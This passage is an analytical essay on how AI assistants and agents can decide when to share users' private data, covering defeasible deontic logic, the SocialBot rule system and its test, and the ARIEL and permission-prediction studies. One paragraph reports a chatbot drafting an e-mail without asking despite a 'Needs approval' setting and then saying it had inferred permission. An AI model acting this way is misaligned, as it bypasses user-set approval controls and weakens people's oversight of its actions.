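A designer could easily miss the difference and write rule 4 as another permission, which lets the assistant share data about someone who consents and outranks rule 3. The verdict changes when Ben has consented and Karli has not. The new rule 4 conflicts with every ban on sharing, including rule 1, and nobody has ranked rule 4 against rule 1. The assistant can derive neither a permission nor a prohibition, so sharing is weakly permitted. The result is worse if rankings carry over from one pair to the next, which Nair and Horty consider a natural assumption. Rule 4 then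 outranks rule 1 through rules 3 and 2, and Ben can authorise the assistant to pass on what it read in Karli's messages.

Ranking rule 1 above the new rule 4 to fix this would create a circle, in which rule 1 defeats rule 4, rule 4 defeats rule 3, rule 3 defeats rule 2, and rule 2 defeats rule 1. Governatori and colleagues exclude circular rankings from their consistency results. The exclusion makes sense because, if both Karli and Ben consent, the circular ranking yields both a permission to share and a prohibition on sharing.

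The better solution is to make rule 4 a true undercutter. In Reiter's logic, the designer can add "the other person has not consented" to the justification of rule 3, so that Ben's consent blocks the rule. Piazza and Sabatini build exceptions in a similar way. In their example, a religious norm requires men to wear tefillin, small boxes containing scripture, when they pray, except at night. The norm doesn't apply then, but it doesn't forbid wearing them either.

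In defeasible deontic logic, the designer can split rule 3 into two steps. The first normally classifies data about another person as protected, and the second forbids sharing protected data. Ben's consent is a defeater against the first step, so the second does not apply, and rule 1 is unaffected.

### When a second prohibition applies

The choice matters again when the operator adds a fifth rule, which forbids sending health information by text message. Karli and Ben have both agreed that the assistant may text her sister about his illness. The operator wants its rule to hold whatever the user says, so it ranks rule 5 above rule 2.

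If rule 4 undercuts rule 3, it has no effect on rule 5, because Ben's consent removes only the need to protect him. Rule 5 then defeats Karli's permission, and the assistant may not send the text. If rule 4 is instead a permission in its own right, it also opposes rule 5, and the operator must rank rule 5 above both permissions. If the operator forgets to rank it above rule 4, the prohibition no longer follows and sending the text becomes weakly permitted. On this reading, every new ban must be ranked above every permission that might oppose it.

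Two prohibitions may also be stronger together than either is alone. Nair and Horty imagine a man who doesn't want to travel to an inconvenient wedding. He wouldn't go to see one of his aunts, but he would go to see two. Similarly, Karli's permission might outweigh the sensitivity of health data or the insecurity of text messages, but not both at once. Defeasible deontic logic compares each prohibition with the permissions separately, so the designer has to write another, higher-ranking rule for the combination. A rule that has been undercut, however, adds no strength to the others.

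According to Nair and Horty, Pollock held that a reason can undercut another only if it is at least as strong, but Horty dropped this condition. The condition matters here because Ben is not a user, and in most systems he would rank below the operator that wrote rule 3. Horty's view fits this case better because Ben is waiving a protection that exists for his benefit, not challenging the operator's authority.

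Some fixed rules may also work by undercutting. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the example of Colin, who promises his wife that he will consider only their son's interests when choosing a school. A private school's fees are still a reason against it, but Colin may not consider them. A hospital could similarly make its assistant disregard patients' permissions when it handles other patients' requests. Nair and Horty regard such "exclusionary reasons" as undercutters in practical life, but Adams, in *In defense of exclusionary reasons*, contrasts them with undercutters. An unreliable witness gives no support for a conclusion, whereas a patient's permission may be genuine even though the assistant cannot act on it.

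### When nobody has ranked the rules

Nobody can foresee every conflict, and some reasons may be impossible to rank. Nair and Horty cite Jean-Paul Sartre's wartime student, torn between joining the Free French and caring for his mother. They also describe someone who accidentally promises each of two identical twins a private dinner on the same evening. A household assistant could easily face a conflict like the second if two parents have equal authority over a family calendar and one lets it share an appointment that the other wants kept private.

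Without a ranking, default logic offers several extensions and defeasible deontic logic derives neither a permission nor a prohibition. Scholars disagree about what follows from that. Governatori (2024), in *Weak Permission is not Well-Founded, Grounded and Stable*, discusses the *Sea Watch 3*, a rescue ship that Italy banned in 2019 from rescuing migrants in Italian waters, although maritime law required it to help vessels in distress. In his version, a ship that is permitted *not* to help must alert the authorities and keep clear of the area. Suppose the conflict between the ban and the duty has no solution. On one view, no permission not to help follows, so the ship may stay. On another, the failure to derive a duty to help makes not helping weakly permitted, so the ship must leave.

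Governatori proves that several standard methods for programming such rules do not produce the weak permission when obligations conflict. Two assistants with identical rules could therefore treat an unresolved conflict differently if their developers chose different methods.

Governatori and Rotolo (2023), in *Deontic Ambiguities in Legal Reasoning*, argue that the law sometimes needs both approaches in the same case. Suppose the evidence for and against a defendant's responsibility is equally good. The court should find the defendant not guilty, but it should not conclude that the accusation was wrongful and award compensation, because the evidence never settled whether the defendant was responsible. An assistant could likewise withhold an appointment while the parents disagree, without recording that the family forbids sharing it.

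A simple safeguard is to let the assistant share information only if it can derive a strong permission. This expresses prohibitive closure in the logic, and it gives the same result whichever view of weak permission the developers adopt. It is also less drastic than a policy engine in which bans always override permissions, because there rule 1 would always defeat rule 2 and Karli could never consent to anything.

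When the assistant finds no permission, it still has to do something. Thomason doubts that either the credulous or the sceptical approach suits an agent that has to act, since what several plans have in common may not be a workable plan. Refusing is usually safe, and asking is better if the person who answers has authority over the information. In the parents' case, the assistant should ask both parents.

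Refusing to share information does not resolve the conflict if another rule requires the disclosure. Neufeld describes a supervising program for learning agents that first removes every action that violates the rules. If no action is left, it scores the actions by how much they violate the rules and recommends the one with the smallest violation. Neufeld tested a related method on a version of Pac-Man in which the rules forbid eating ghosts. Scoring disclosures of private information would be much harder, because somebody would have to decide how bad each one is.

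Thomason notes that a cautious reasoner who refuses to use uncertain defaults may accept conclusions that those defaults would have blocked. Suppose the assistant isn't sure whether a message about chemotherapy refers to Ben or Karli. If it ignores rule 3 because it can't prove that the message is about someone other than Karli, it will share the news on Karli's consent alone. The fallback should therefore also cover doubts about the facts, at least where a prohibition depends on them.

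### Who supplies the ranking?

The designer arguably makes the privacy judgement when ranking the rules, before the logic derives anything. If Karli consents to sharing Ben's illness and Ben does not, the logic forbids the disclosure only because rule 3 outranks rule 2. A designer who thinks users should be free to talk about their friends can reverse the order, and the logic will then permit the disclosure.

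Part of the ranking can come from the rules themselves. Poole (1985), in *On the Comparison of Theories*, formalized a preference for the most specific explanation when defaults lead to different answers. Rule 2 applies to a narrower set of cases than rule 1, so this preference would rank it higher without any further decision. But it doesn't rank rules 2 and 3, because one covers data that the user consents to share, the other covers data about other people, and neither set of cases contains the other. Specificity therefore leaves open whether Karli may consent on Ben's behalf.

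Nair and Horty reply that people can reason about priorities as they do about anything else. Priority can come from specificity, reliability or authority. A meteorologist's forecast counts for more than a passer-by's, and a colonel's orders override a major's. In Horty's system, priorities can be the conclusions of defaults. A designer could add a default that rules protecting a person outrank permissions given by anyone else, and derive from it that rule 3 outranks rule 2. Another designer might propose that a user's instructions outrank general rules. Those two defaults then conflict and need a ranking of their own, which can be disputed in the same way, so eventually somebody has to choose one.

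A better answer is that no logic supplies its own premises. Nair and Horty compare the logic of reasons to ordinary logic, which does not have to determine which propositions are true. A designer can use the logic of reasons to find the consequences of a ranking, including ones that are easy to miss. For instance, it was not obvious that treating Ben's consent as a permission might let him release information from Karli's messages. This is useful, but the verdicts still have no more authority than the person who wrote the ranking.

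Thomason points out that individuals must learn their default rules, and he knows of no good theory of how they distinguish an exception to a default from evidence against it. If Karli repeatedly asks her assistant to tell her sister how Ben is doing, and Ben never objects, the assistant could treat each occasion as an exception to rule 3 or conclude that the rule is wrong for this group of friends.

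## SocialBot, an assistant that learns privacy rules from its users

Olson's program for applying the inheritance calculus runs inside SocialBot, an assistant that members of a university computer science department use through Microsoft Teams. They tell it which foods, drinks and academic topics they like or dislike, and they can ask it about their colleagues. Each user decides who may hear what about her, so nobody has to rank the rules of different speakers. The researchers' ethics protocol excluded more sensitive subjects, such as political preferences.

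SocialBot belongs to a family of systems called Companions. Forbus and Hinrichs, in *Analogy and Qualitative Representations in the Companion Cognitive Architecture*, describe the aim as software that collaborates with people over long periods. SocialBot uses hand-written rules to translate each sentence into logic and a knowledge base to supply facts, such as that juice is a drink. It does not rely on a large language model. Olson and colleagues object that such models are open to manipulation and have no theoretical foundation for reasoning about norms. With their approach, however, SocialBot understands only a narrow range of sentences.

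*Companion-based Information Kiosk*, a Northwestern University page about a related project, gives user authentication as one reason for using Teams, because it lets a Companion build up a model of each person over time. Authentication also matters for privacy, because if Socrates could log in as somebody else, he could get information that the assistant was told not to share with him.

### From a sentence to a norm frame

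When a user states a rule, SocialBot stores it as a norm frame, a record of the behaviour the rule is about, the context in which it applies and the evaluation (obligatory, optional or impermissible). For example, Karli says, "You must share my likes about AI." The frame for this sentence contains:

- **Behaviour:** SocialBot reveals a liking of Karli's, and the liking is about artificial intelligence.
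- **Context:** none, so the rule always applies.
- **Evaluation:** obligatory.

The behaviour has slots for the sender, the recipient, the person whose preference it is and the topic. These match four of the five parameters of contextual integrity. The fifth, a condition on the disclosure, can go into the context. Karli did not name a recipient, so that slot stays open and the frame covers telling anyone.

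A frame can also refer to a person by role. In the frame for "You may share my prescriptions with my husband," the context requires that someone is Karli's husband, and the behaviour makes that person the recipient. If Karli divorces and remarries, her first husband loses the permission and her second gains it as soon as the knowledge base records the change. She would probably want her first husband to lose the permission, but she might not want her second to gain it.

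Olson and Salas-Damian wrote 57 language rules for recognising statements about sharing preferences. Olson had tested a more general set of such rules on 105 sentences about etiquette and morals, 50 of which stated a norm. The rules recognised 48 of the 50, missing sentences such as "You can play songs at concerts." They also misclassified two ordinary sentences as norms, including "Jack was sleeping in the elevator." If an assistant shares nothing without permission, missing a permission only makes it withhold information it was allowed to share. Missing a ban is worse if the user has also given a broader permission, because the assistant can then share what the user banned.

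### The check before an answer

Suppose Karli has told SocialBot that she likes AI and that it must share this. Her colleague Jan then asks what Karli likes. SocialBot takes these steps:

1. It translates the question into a request by Jan for Karli's likes and collects the facts of the conversation so far as the context.
2. It looks up what Karli likes and finds artificial intelligence. If it found nothing, it would reply, "I don't know."
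3. It tries to prove that Karli considers it permissible to reveal this liking to Jan in this context.
4. If the proof succeeds, it tells Jan that Karli likes artificial intelligence. If not, it replies, "Sorry I can't say."

Although Karli said "must", SocialBot does not set out to tell anyone about her interest in AI. It uses its norms only to block plans, and when it checks a plan, it treats both obligatory and optional acts as permitted. If a user told such an assistant "You must share my health conditions with my children", it would wait for the children to ask.

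The order of SocialBot's steps also reveals information. In one sample dialogue in Olson's dissertation, Plato says he likes juice and later forbids SocialBot to share his drink preferences. When Socrates asks whether Plato likes juice, the correct reply is "I can't say." In a companion dialogue with the same rules, Socrates asks about pizza, which Plato has never mentioned, and the correct reply is "I don't know." SocialBot refuses only after it has found a matching preference, so anyone who knows this can take "I can't say" as a yes. Giving the same reply in both cases would prevent this, but Socrates would no longer learn whether SocialBot has any information on the subject.

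### Inference Rule 1

The third step uses what Olson and colleagues call Inference Rule 1. Let *b* be the act that SocialBot is considering and *c* the current context. An arrow means "entails", so *b* → P says that doing *b* is always a way of doing P. In simplified notation, the rule and its two exceptions are:

- **Rule 1.** *b* is permissible in *c* if the user has stated a permission for act P in context C, where *b* → P and *c* → C, and no ban defeats that permission.
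- **Exception 1.1.** A ban on act F defeats the permission if the user stated the ban later, it applies in *c*, and P → F.
- **Exception 1.2.** A ban on act F, stated at any time, defeats the permission if it applies in *c*, *b* → F, and P does not entail F.

P → F means that the ban subsumes the permission: whatever the permission covers, the ban covers too. (The formal definition of "subsume" in the 2026 paper has the two norms the other way round, but the proofs use the word in this sense.)

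The program tests whether one act entails another by simulating the first. To find out whether telling someone about Karli's dementia entails sharing her medical records, it creates a temporary store of facts in which it has told an unnamed person about the dementia. It then checks whether it has shared her medical records in that store. It finds that it has, because the knowledge base lists sharing a dementia record as a kind of sharing medical records.

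*Reasoning and Planning with Dynamic Social Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2025) applies the rule to two of Karli's statements: "You may share my medical records" and "Do not tell my husband what prescriptions I am taking." When her daughter asks about her health, only the permission covers the answer, so the assistant tells her. When her husband asks whether she takes a particular medicine, both statements cover the answer. Sharing medical records does not always mean telling the husband about prescriptions, so under Exception 1.2 the assistant does not answer.

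Together, the exceptions let a permission override a ban only if the permission came later and the ban covers at least the same acts. In every other case where the two overlap, the ban applies.

### Closure

Rule 1 can only prove that acts are permissible. Under prohibitive closure, which the 2025 paper adopts "for safety", SocialBot treats any act it cannot prove permissible as impermissible. Logicians call this negation as failure.

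Closure protects users from some gaps in the assistant's knowledge but not from others. Suppose the knowledge base does not list lemonade as a drink. If Plato allows SocialBot to share his drink preferences, it won't reveal that he likes lemonade, which does little harm. But if he allows it to share all his preferences but forbids it to share those about drinks, it will reveal that he likes lemonade because the ban won't cover it.

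Inference Rule 2, the counterpart of Rule 1 for less sensitive acts, is used to prove that acts are impermissible. Permissive closure then allows any act not proved impermissible. The one exception is that a later permission defeats an earlier ban that subsumes it. As printed, the exception omits the requirement that the act under consideration fall under the later permission. If Karli bans sharing her medical records and then lets the assistant tell her husband about her prescriptions, the permission defeats the ban for every recipient, and permissive closure allows the assistant to tell her employer. Adding an entailment test for this requirement would fix the rule. SocialBot is unaffected because it uses Rule 1, which includes the corresponding test.

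### The four theorems

Olson and colleagues prove four theorems about Rule 1, which between them cover direct, indirect and intersecting conflicts.

1. A later permission makes an exception to a ban that subsumes it. This holds for bans the user has stated and for the unstated ban that closure supplies.
2. A later ban cancels any earlier permission that it subsumes, as when Karli's ban on sharing her records withdraws her instruction about the children.
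3. A narrower ban makes an exception to a broader permission, whichever came first.
4. If a ban and a permission overlap only in part, the ban prevails in the overlap, whichever came first.

The researchers illustrate the fourth theorem with Karli's instruction not to upset her husband, which limits her permission to share her records. The rule handles a variation rather well, in which Karli forbids the assistant to upset her husband and later says that it may tell him about her operation. If the news will upset him however he hears it, then telling him entails upsetting him, so the ban subsumes the permission, and under the first theorem the assistant may tell him. Karli must have accepted that he would be upset, or her permission would be useless. If the news will upset him only when he hears it at work, the ban and the permission partly overlap, and under the fourth theorem the assistant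 may tell him at home but not at work.

SocialBot can never conclude that an act is both permissible and not permissible. Olson and colleagues say the theorems show this, but closure already guarantees it, because "impermissible" here just means "not provably permissible". The two verdicts could not coincide even if the exceptions were quite different, for example if the latest statement always prevailed. The theorems do show which of two statements prevails.

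### Comparison with the 2024 calculus

In his dissertation, Olson compares Rule 1 with the original calculus on sixteen combinations of a ban with a permission or duty. Both systems forbid the act in twelve of them. The other four begin with a ban, followed by a permission or duty that covers the same acts or fewer. In these four, Rule 1 permits everything the later statement covers. The calculus concludes at most that acts more specific than the one Karli mentioned are not obligatory.

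The table shows the difference in ordinary requests. Karli makes two statements, and then her husband or her daughter asks what prescriptions she is taking. "Open" means the calculus establishes that the assistant doesn't have to answer, but not whether it is allowed to.

| First statement | Second statement | Husband asks: Rule 1 | Husband asks: 2024 calculus | Daughter asks: Rule 1 | Daughter asks: 2024 calculus |
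|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not share my medical records | You may share my prescriptions | Tell him | Open | Tell her | Open |
| You may share my prescriptions | Do not share my medical records | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| You may share my medical records | Do not tell my husband my prescriptions | Refuse | Refuse | Tell her | Open |
| Do not tell my husband my prescriptions | You may share my medical records | Refuse | Refuse | Tell her | Open |

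Every disagreement arises because SocialBot applies a general permission to specific acts and the calculus does not. The calculus also makes no assumption about acts on which it has no verdict. If a designer added prohibitive closure to it, each "open" would become a refusal, and the assistant would refuse all eight requests in the table. Karli would then have to permit each disclosure in the exact terms someone later used to request it.

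Olson admits that SocialBot's stronger reading of permissions will cause unwanted disclosures when users have not yet stated every exception they intend. Exception 1.2 limits the damage by letting a user narrow a permission at any time with a single ban, which a later permission will not override by accident.

### The experiment

To test SocialBot, the researchers generated 1,536 short dialogues that cover every type of conflict, combined with different preferences, rules and questions. In each dialogue, one simulated user states two preferences and two rules about sharing them, and a second user asks a question. The researchers labelled each dialogue by hand with the correct reply. They then fed SocialBot the sentences one at a time, and its reply matched the label in all 1,536 dialogues.

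In dialogue 766, Plato, who likes juice and soda, tells SocialBot not to share his drink preferences with Socrates, but then allows it to share those about juice. Socrates asks what Plato likes.

SocialBot finds two preferences, one for soda and one for juice. No permission covers soda, so closure forbids mentioning it. The permission about juice covers telling Socrates because Plato did not specify a recipient. The ban also covers this, since juice is a drink. Sharing a preference about juice does not always mean sharing it with Socrates, so the ban does not subsume the permission, and Exception 1.2 defeats the permission for this act. SocialBot replies that it can't say, which matches the label.

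If Aristotle had asked, the ban would not apply, and the rule would let SocialBot mention juice but not soda. To let Socrates hear about juice, Plato would have to say explicitly, "You may share my preferences about juice with Socrates." That permission falls entirely within the ban, so it would prevail because it came later.

A perfect score is good evidence that the program does what its designers intended. It translated every sentence well enough to apply the rule, and the rule gave the expected result in each kind of conflict. Olson and colleagues also report that the result is statistically significant, since a program choosing at random among five replies would almost never get every answer right. This adds little, because nobody would expect such a program to guess. A comparison with a simpler rule, such as always following the latest statement, would have been more useful.

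The experiment cannot show that the verdicts are what users want, because the researchers who designed the rule also decided which replies were correct. In labelling dialogue 766, they assumed that Plato still wants to keep his taste for juice from Socrates, but a real user in Plato's place might have meant the second sentence to include Socrates. The researchers acknowledge that the data are synthetic and cover only one kind of act, sharing a preference. Each dialogue also contains only two rules, in kinds of sentences that the researchers had written language rules for.

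Real conversations would be a better test. Olson wrote in 2025 that the team was continually collecting users' interactions with SocialBot, but that covering all the combinations this way would take quite some time. The 2026 paper says much the same and reports no results from these interactions. It is a preprint posted in May 2026 and, according to its repository record, has not been peer-reviewed.

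### A ban that a broader permission cannot lift

Real users seem most likely to dispute a verdict that follows from the third theorem. Suppose Karli tells an assistant that uses Rule 1, "Do not tell my husband what prescriptions I'm taking." A year later she says, "You may tell my husband anything in my medical records." Her new permission also covers her allergies and operations, so it is broader than the ban, and Exception 1.2 keeps the ban in force. Most people, however, would take "anything" to include her prescriptions and conclude that she had changed her mind.

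To lift the ban, Karli has to give a later permission that is no broader than the ban, such as "You may tell my husband what prescriptions I'm taking." She can do that only if she remembers the ban. The assistant doesn't remind her, because it checks her rules only when somebody asks a question, and it sends its refusal to her husband.

SocialBot applies general permissions to specific acts, so the two statements do conflict, and the researchers chose to let the ban win. A later broad ban therefore cancels an earlier narrow permission, but a later broad permission does not cancel an earlier narrow ban. This matches the legal maxim that general laws do not repeal earlier special ones, but only when the special one is a ban.

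There are good reasons to lean towards refusal besides the difficulty of undoing a disclosure. Karli must have been thinking of this particular disclosure when she banned it, whereas someone who gives a sweeping permission may not have every consequence in mind. People also tend to regard what they tell an assistant as private. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, surveyed 300 ChatGPT users in the United States, and 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or more than sensitive. That finding supports caution in general, but it isn't evidence of what people want when they have given an assistant two conflicting instructions.

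However, refusal is not always the safer mistake. If Karli collapses and her husband needs to tell the ambulance crew what medication she takes, a refusal could do more harm than any disclosure to him, and she may have given the broad permission for such an emergency. The argument about what she had in mind is convincing if she said only "You may share my medical records," which does not mention her husband, but weak if she said that the assistant may tell *him* anything. Rule 1 does not distinguish between these two permissions, because it depends only on the breadth and order of statements.

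A better solution would be for the assistant to remind Karli of the ban when she gives the broader permission and ask whether the ban still applies. The assistant can already detect the overlap, since its entailment test shows that the banned act falls under the new permission. Olson suggests similarly asking the speaker when a sentence is ambiguous, but SocialBot's published plan for answering questions contains no such step.

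### One person's norms at a time

When Jan asks about one of Karli's preferences, SocialBot's permissibility check searches only Karli's statements. Olson defends this by arguing that the privacy norms that matter for sharing information are those of its single owner. This is reasonable for a taste in juice, but less reasonable for a fact that concerns two people, such as that Karli and Jan are seeing the same therapist, because each of them might give a different instruction about sharing it.

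Olson has also proposed using a separate method, which combines many people's statements, to infer a new user's norms from those of a group she belongs to. This would let SocialBot share information about people who have not yet given it instructions. But it would weaken the protection that prohibitive closure gives them, because SocialBot could share a newcomer's preferences based on her colleagues' permissions.

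Neither approach provides for a rule from the department that runs the assistant. If the department forbade SocialBot to discuss what staff eat and drink, the program would have no record of that ban to consult when checking Karli's permission, and no ranking of speakers to decide whether the ban or the permission prevails. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot weigh the norms of several people, and they leave this to future work.

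## Personal agents that apply old permissions to new requests

SocialBot looks for rules that a user has stated, but people often give permission without stating a rule. Suppose Karli asks a personal agent to book a table. The restaurant asks for a phone number, and she lets the agent share hers. A month later she asks the agent to book a hotel room, and the hotel also asks for her number. The agent has to work out whether her permission for the restaurant covers the hotel.

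The agent could ask her every time, but a single trip might involve a dozen such requests, and people who face constant prompts tend to stop reading them. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), a survey of 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents, warns that overwhelmed users often grant more access than they should. The agent could instead treat the matter as settled. Two of the proposed systems learn from users' choices but give them no way to prevent or undo that learning. The survey objects that this extends a one-time decision to all future circumstances.

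Commercial agents also sometimes guess whether they have permission. In mid-2026, Michael and Roesner used the Claude chatbot with a permission set to "Needs approval", and it created an e-mail draft without asking. When asked why, it said it had inferred permission from their prompt. A chatbot's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but the technical record in the browser also marked the action as needing no approval.

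### How ARIEL decides

Flemings, Yi and colleagues, in *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment*, propose a middle course called ARIEL. It is a research system, developed at Google Research and two American universities, and its developers tested it on survey answers, not with people using an agent. It handles a request in four steps:

1. Karli gives the agent a task, and a third party asks for some of her data to complete it.
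2. After another part of the agent has authenticated the request, the agent retrieves the data and Karli's judgments on earlier requests.
3. ARIEL tests whether any earlier judgment settles the new request.
4. If one does, ARIEL allows or denies the disclosure. If not, it escalates the request, which means that Karli decides.

In the third step, ARIEL describes each request by the five parameters of contextual integrity and considers only earlier requests that differ from the new one in at most one of them. It then compares the two differing values on a scale. A language model prepares these scales in advance from Karli's past judgments, and from general social norms where those are insufficient. For example, the model ranks data by sensitivity and recipients by trust and authority. One scale for a test user ran from public information at level 1 to health data at level 6.

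If *p* is the level of the new value and *p′* the level of the old one, two rules apply:

- An earlier approval carries over if *p* ≤ *p′*, so the new request is no riskier.
- An earlier refusal carries over if *p′* ≤ *p*, so the new request is at least as risky.

If a user let a bank have her full Social Security number to open an account, ARIEL infers that the same bank is allowed to have part of the number for the same purpose. If she refused to give a hospital part of the number, ARIEL infers that the hospital isn't allowed to have the full number either.

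These two inferences closely resemble deontic inheritance. Revealing the whole number also reveals part of it, so a ban on revealing the part is also a ban on revealing the whole. Recipients are different. Giving Karli's number to a restaurant doesn't give it to a hotel, so a rule about the restaurant doesn't logically imply anything about the hotel. ARIEL can infer one from the other only because a language model has ranked the two recipients by how much Karli trusts them.

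ARIEL's answer to the hotel also depends on how the agent describes the purposes of the two requests. If it records them as "to reserve a table" and "to reserve a room", the requests differ in both recipient and purpose, and ARIEL asks Karli unless some other judgment applies. If it records both as "to complete a booking", only the recipient differs, and ARIEL shares the number as long as the hotel ranks at least as high for trust as the restaurant.

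When earlier judgments conflict, the majority wins and a tie goes to the user. Suppose Karli has approved two restaurants and refused a car-hire firm, all to complete a booking. If the scale puts all three on the same level as the hotel, the hotel gets her number by two votes to one. SocialBot would be more cautious, because its narrow bans stay in force despite any number of broader permissions. The vote also ignores dates, so a refusal last week counts no more than an approval two years ago. Flemings and colleagues note that ARIEL could escalate such disagreements instead, which seems better for private information.

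### How often ARIEL was right

The test data came from two older surveys about whether particular disclosures were acceptable. The researchers used answers from 500 people in a survey on smart-home voice assistants and 302 people in a survey on students' data. For each person, they gave ARIEL 60 answers as past judgments and held back ten as new requests.

The study compared ARIEL with four ways of prompting a language model directly. Two relied on general norms, and two supplied the person's earlier judgments. The table gives the results with GPT-5 for disclosures that people approved. The F1 score combines the share of the system's approvals that were correct with the share of the person's approvals that the system found.

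| Method | Smart home: F1 | Smart home: requests decided | Education: F1 | Education: requests decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own knowledge of norms | 27.1 | 100% | 62.9 | 100% |
| A list of general norms from the surveys | 58.4 | 100% | 51.2 | 100% |
| The person's earlier judgments | 79.0 | 100% | 74.0 | 100% |
| Earlier judgments, with the option to abstain | 80.0 | 98% | 74.4 | 98% |
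| ARIEL | 87.4 | 76% | 84.8 | 53% |

General norms did poorly because people disagree about what is acceptable. ARIEL's best-known result is a rise from 74.4 to 84.8 on the education data, which the paper reports as a 40.6% reduction in error. But ARIEL's score leaves out the 47% of education requests that it escalated to the user. On the requests that ARIEL did decide, GPT-5 scored 82.0 when given the earlier judgments, compared with 74.0 on all requests. Most of the gain therefore came from recognising which requests to leave to the user, which is still useful because GPT-5 hardly ever abstained on its own.

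The F1 scores for approvals and refusals together imply that ARIEL with GPT-5 made the wrong decision on about 8% of the smart-home requests it answered and 13% of the education requests. The scores don't show how many of these errors were unwanted disclosures and how many were needless refusals.

Flemings and colleagues examined 20 errors ARIEL made when using another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ten came from faulty scales, often because a recipient such as "housemates" appeared only once or twice among a person's answers. In five, the model put a value on the wrong level of a scale. In the other five, the person's own judgments contradicted each other. For example, one person objected to sharing bank details with a finance service to make transactions, but accepted sharing them with the same service when no purpose was stated. ARIEL refused the second request, which was a reasonable inference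 but not what the person wanted.

Each person answered the survey only once, so the test could not measure how well ARIEL performs when someone changes her mind. The system cannot detect such a change. The researchers also did not test it on new users with no earlier judgments.

### What people let an agent share

For *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, a study for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, Wu, Yang and colleagues recruited 205 people in the United States and discarded two people's invalid responses. On a website built for the study, participants trained an imaginary assistant by responding to vignettes, short descriptions of a task and the data it might use. Each participant answered 20 questions about permission, choosing to share always, to share but be asked next time, to refuse but be asked next time, or never to share. In five of the questions,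 the assistant also requested data it did not need.

On average, 55.6% of permission decisions about entertainment data in this study were "always share", compared with 22.2% for finance. Help Net Security's *How researchers are teaching AI agents to ask for permission* reports these figures as shares of participants (around 56% and 22%), but the same person could choose "always" for her music history and something else for another entertainment request. About 83% of participants chose "always share" at least once when the assistant requested only necessary data.

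The results for travel-booking tools are the closest to Karli's case. About 33% of decisions were to share always, and 45%, the most common answer, were to share that time but be asked again the next time.

The researchers then built a model to predict people's decisions. They gave a language model each person's earlier decisions, age range, education, gender, experience with AI and attitude to privacy. They also gave it suggestions from collaborative filtering, which looks for people who have made similar choices. The combined model was right 85.1% of the time. When it answered only if its confidence was high, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it answered only about 26% of requests.

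These figures are less impressive than they look, because the test included only decisions to share always or never. More than half of all decisions in the study were some form of "ask me next time", so the model was not tested on recognising when a person wanted to be asked. About 69% of the test decisions were approvals, so an agent that always shared would have been right about 69% of the time. The model was right 66.9% of the time without any of a person's earlier decisions, and 77.7% of the time with decisions from only one to four tasks.

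Accuracy also varied by type of data, from 100% for fitness goals to 59% for payment details, where the model mostly erred by withholding details that people were willing to share. Overall, when it had to decide every request, the model would have shared about 15% of the data that people had said never to share.

Past decisions are an imperfect guide even when an agent predicts them correctly. Wu and colleagues found that when participants mistakenly thought data was necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time. If Karli gave the restaurant her number only because she thought it was required, an agent that learns from her approval will repeat her mistake by giving it to the hotel.

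### The hotel request in the two logics

Neither study uses deontic logic or a logic of defeat, but both logics can be applied to the hotel example. Suppose Karli once told the agent, "Do not share my phone number," and then approved the restaurant's request. The verdict depends on how the agent records that approval.

| Recorded permission | 2024 calculus | SocialBot's Rule 1 | A logic where permission outranks the ban |
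|---|---|---|---|
| "You may give this restaurant my number" | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| "You may give my number to a business I book with" | Open | Share | Share |

On the first reading, Karli has made an exception for one restaurant, and her ban still covers the hotel in both the calculus and SocialBot. In a logic of defeat, the permission outranks the ban but does not apply to hotels, so nothing defeats the ban.

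On the second reading, the permission covers the hotel. The calculus lifts the ban but, as with Karli's prescriptions, does not determine whether the agent may share. The other two methods allow sharing.

Karli only said yes to a request. She said neither sentence, so somebody has to decide what kind of act she approved before the logics can be applied. Her answer doesn't show whether she agreed because she wanted to be reachable about her booking, which would make the hotel a similar case, or because she knows the restaurant's owner, which would not.

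A designer could make the extension itself defeasible, so that approval for one booking normally covers similar bookings but can be outweighed or undercut. "Never give a hotel my number" outweighs Karli's restaurant approval, while "yes, but ask me next time" undercuts it. The second answer doesn't forbid the agent to give the hotel her number, but it means her earlier approval no longer supports doing so. An agent that stores only "yes" loses her request to be asked again. Even if it stores her full answer, the designer must still specify which bookings count as similar.

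ARIEL leaves that choice largely to a language model, which could produce odd results. The six-level scale described above puts both contact information and social connections on level 4. If the model placed Karli's phone number and her list of friends there, her approval to share the number would also count as approval to give the same restaurant her friends' names for the same purpose.

The agent might also infer permission from Karli's new instruction to book the room. If the hotel accepts no booking without a phone number, booking the room entails sharing the number. In the inheritance calculus, the obligation to book then implies an obligation to share, which overrides her old ban because the new instruction came later. This is plausible for a phone number, but the same reasoning would let the agent send a passport scan if the hotel required one, whether or not Karli knew about the requirement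 when she asked for the room. People who want a task done do not always accept every disclosure it requires. Participants in the study by Wu and colleagues withheld passport information in 54% of requests.

A better solution is for the agent to ask, when Karli first approves the restaurant, whether her answer covers only this restaurant, all restaurants or any business she books with. The four options in the permission study let people say whether they wanted to be asked again, but not which other recipients their answer covered. A question about scope takes slightly longer to answer, but it could prevent many later prompts and let the logic use a permission that Karli has stated.

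### Is a predicted permission a permission?

One objection is that even an accurate prediction that a user would agree if asked is not permission, because she has not given it. Similarly, a surgeon who correctly guesses that a patient would agree to an operation has not obtained the patient's consent.

The objection is weaker when an agent interprets a decision the user has made. Someone who gives a bank her full Social Security number has little reason to complain that the bank knows the last four digits. The objection is much stronger against collaborative filtering, which may allow the hotel to have Karli's number because people with similar habits would share theirs, even though those people have no authority over hers. ARIEL falls in between, because its scales draw partly on the user's own judgments and partly on general norms.

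The agent makes fewer errors because it escalates uncertain cases and acts alone only when the answer is fairly clear. But at 94.4% accuracy, about one in 18 of its confident predictions is still wrong. The agent would not ask Karli about those cases, so she might never find out about the errors.

Defenders can also argue that mistakes are easy to correct. Wu and colleagues recommend controls for revoking permissions and giving feedback, and ARIEL can identify the earlier judgment behind each decision. With these tools, Karli could stop the next hotel from getting her number, but she could not take it back from this one. Only six of the 21 existing systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed clearly let users change or revoke permissions. They found no setting in Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, for withdrawing access to a folder once a user had granted it.

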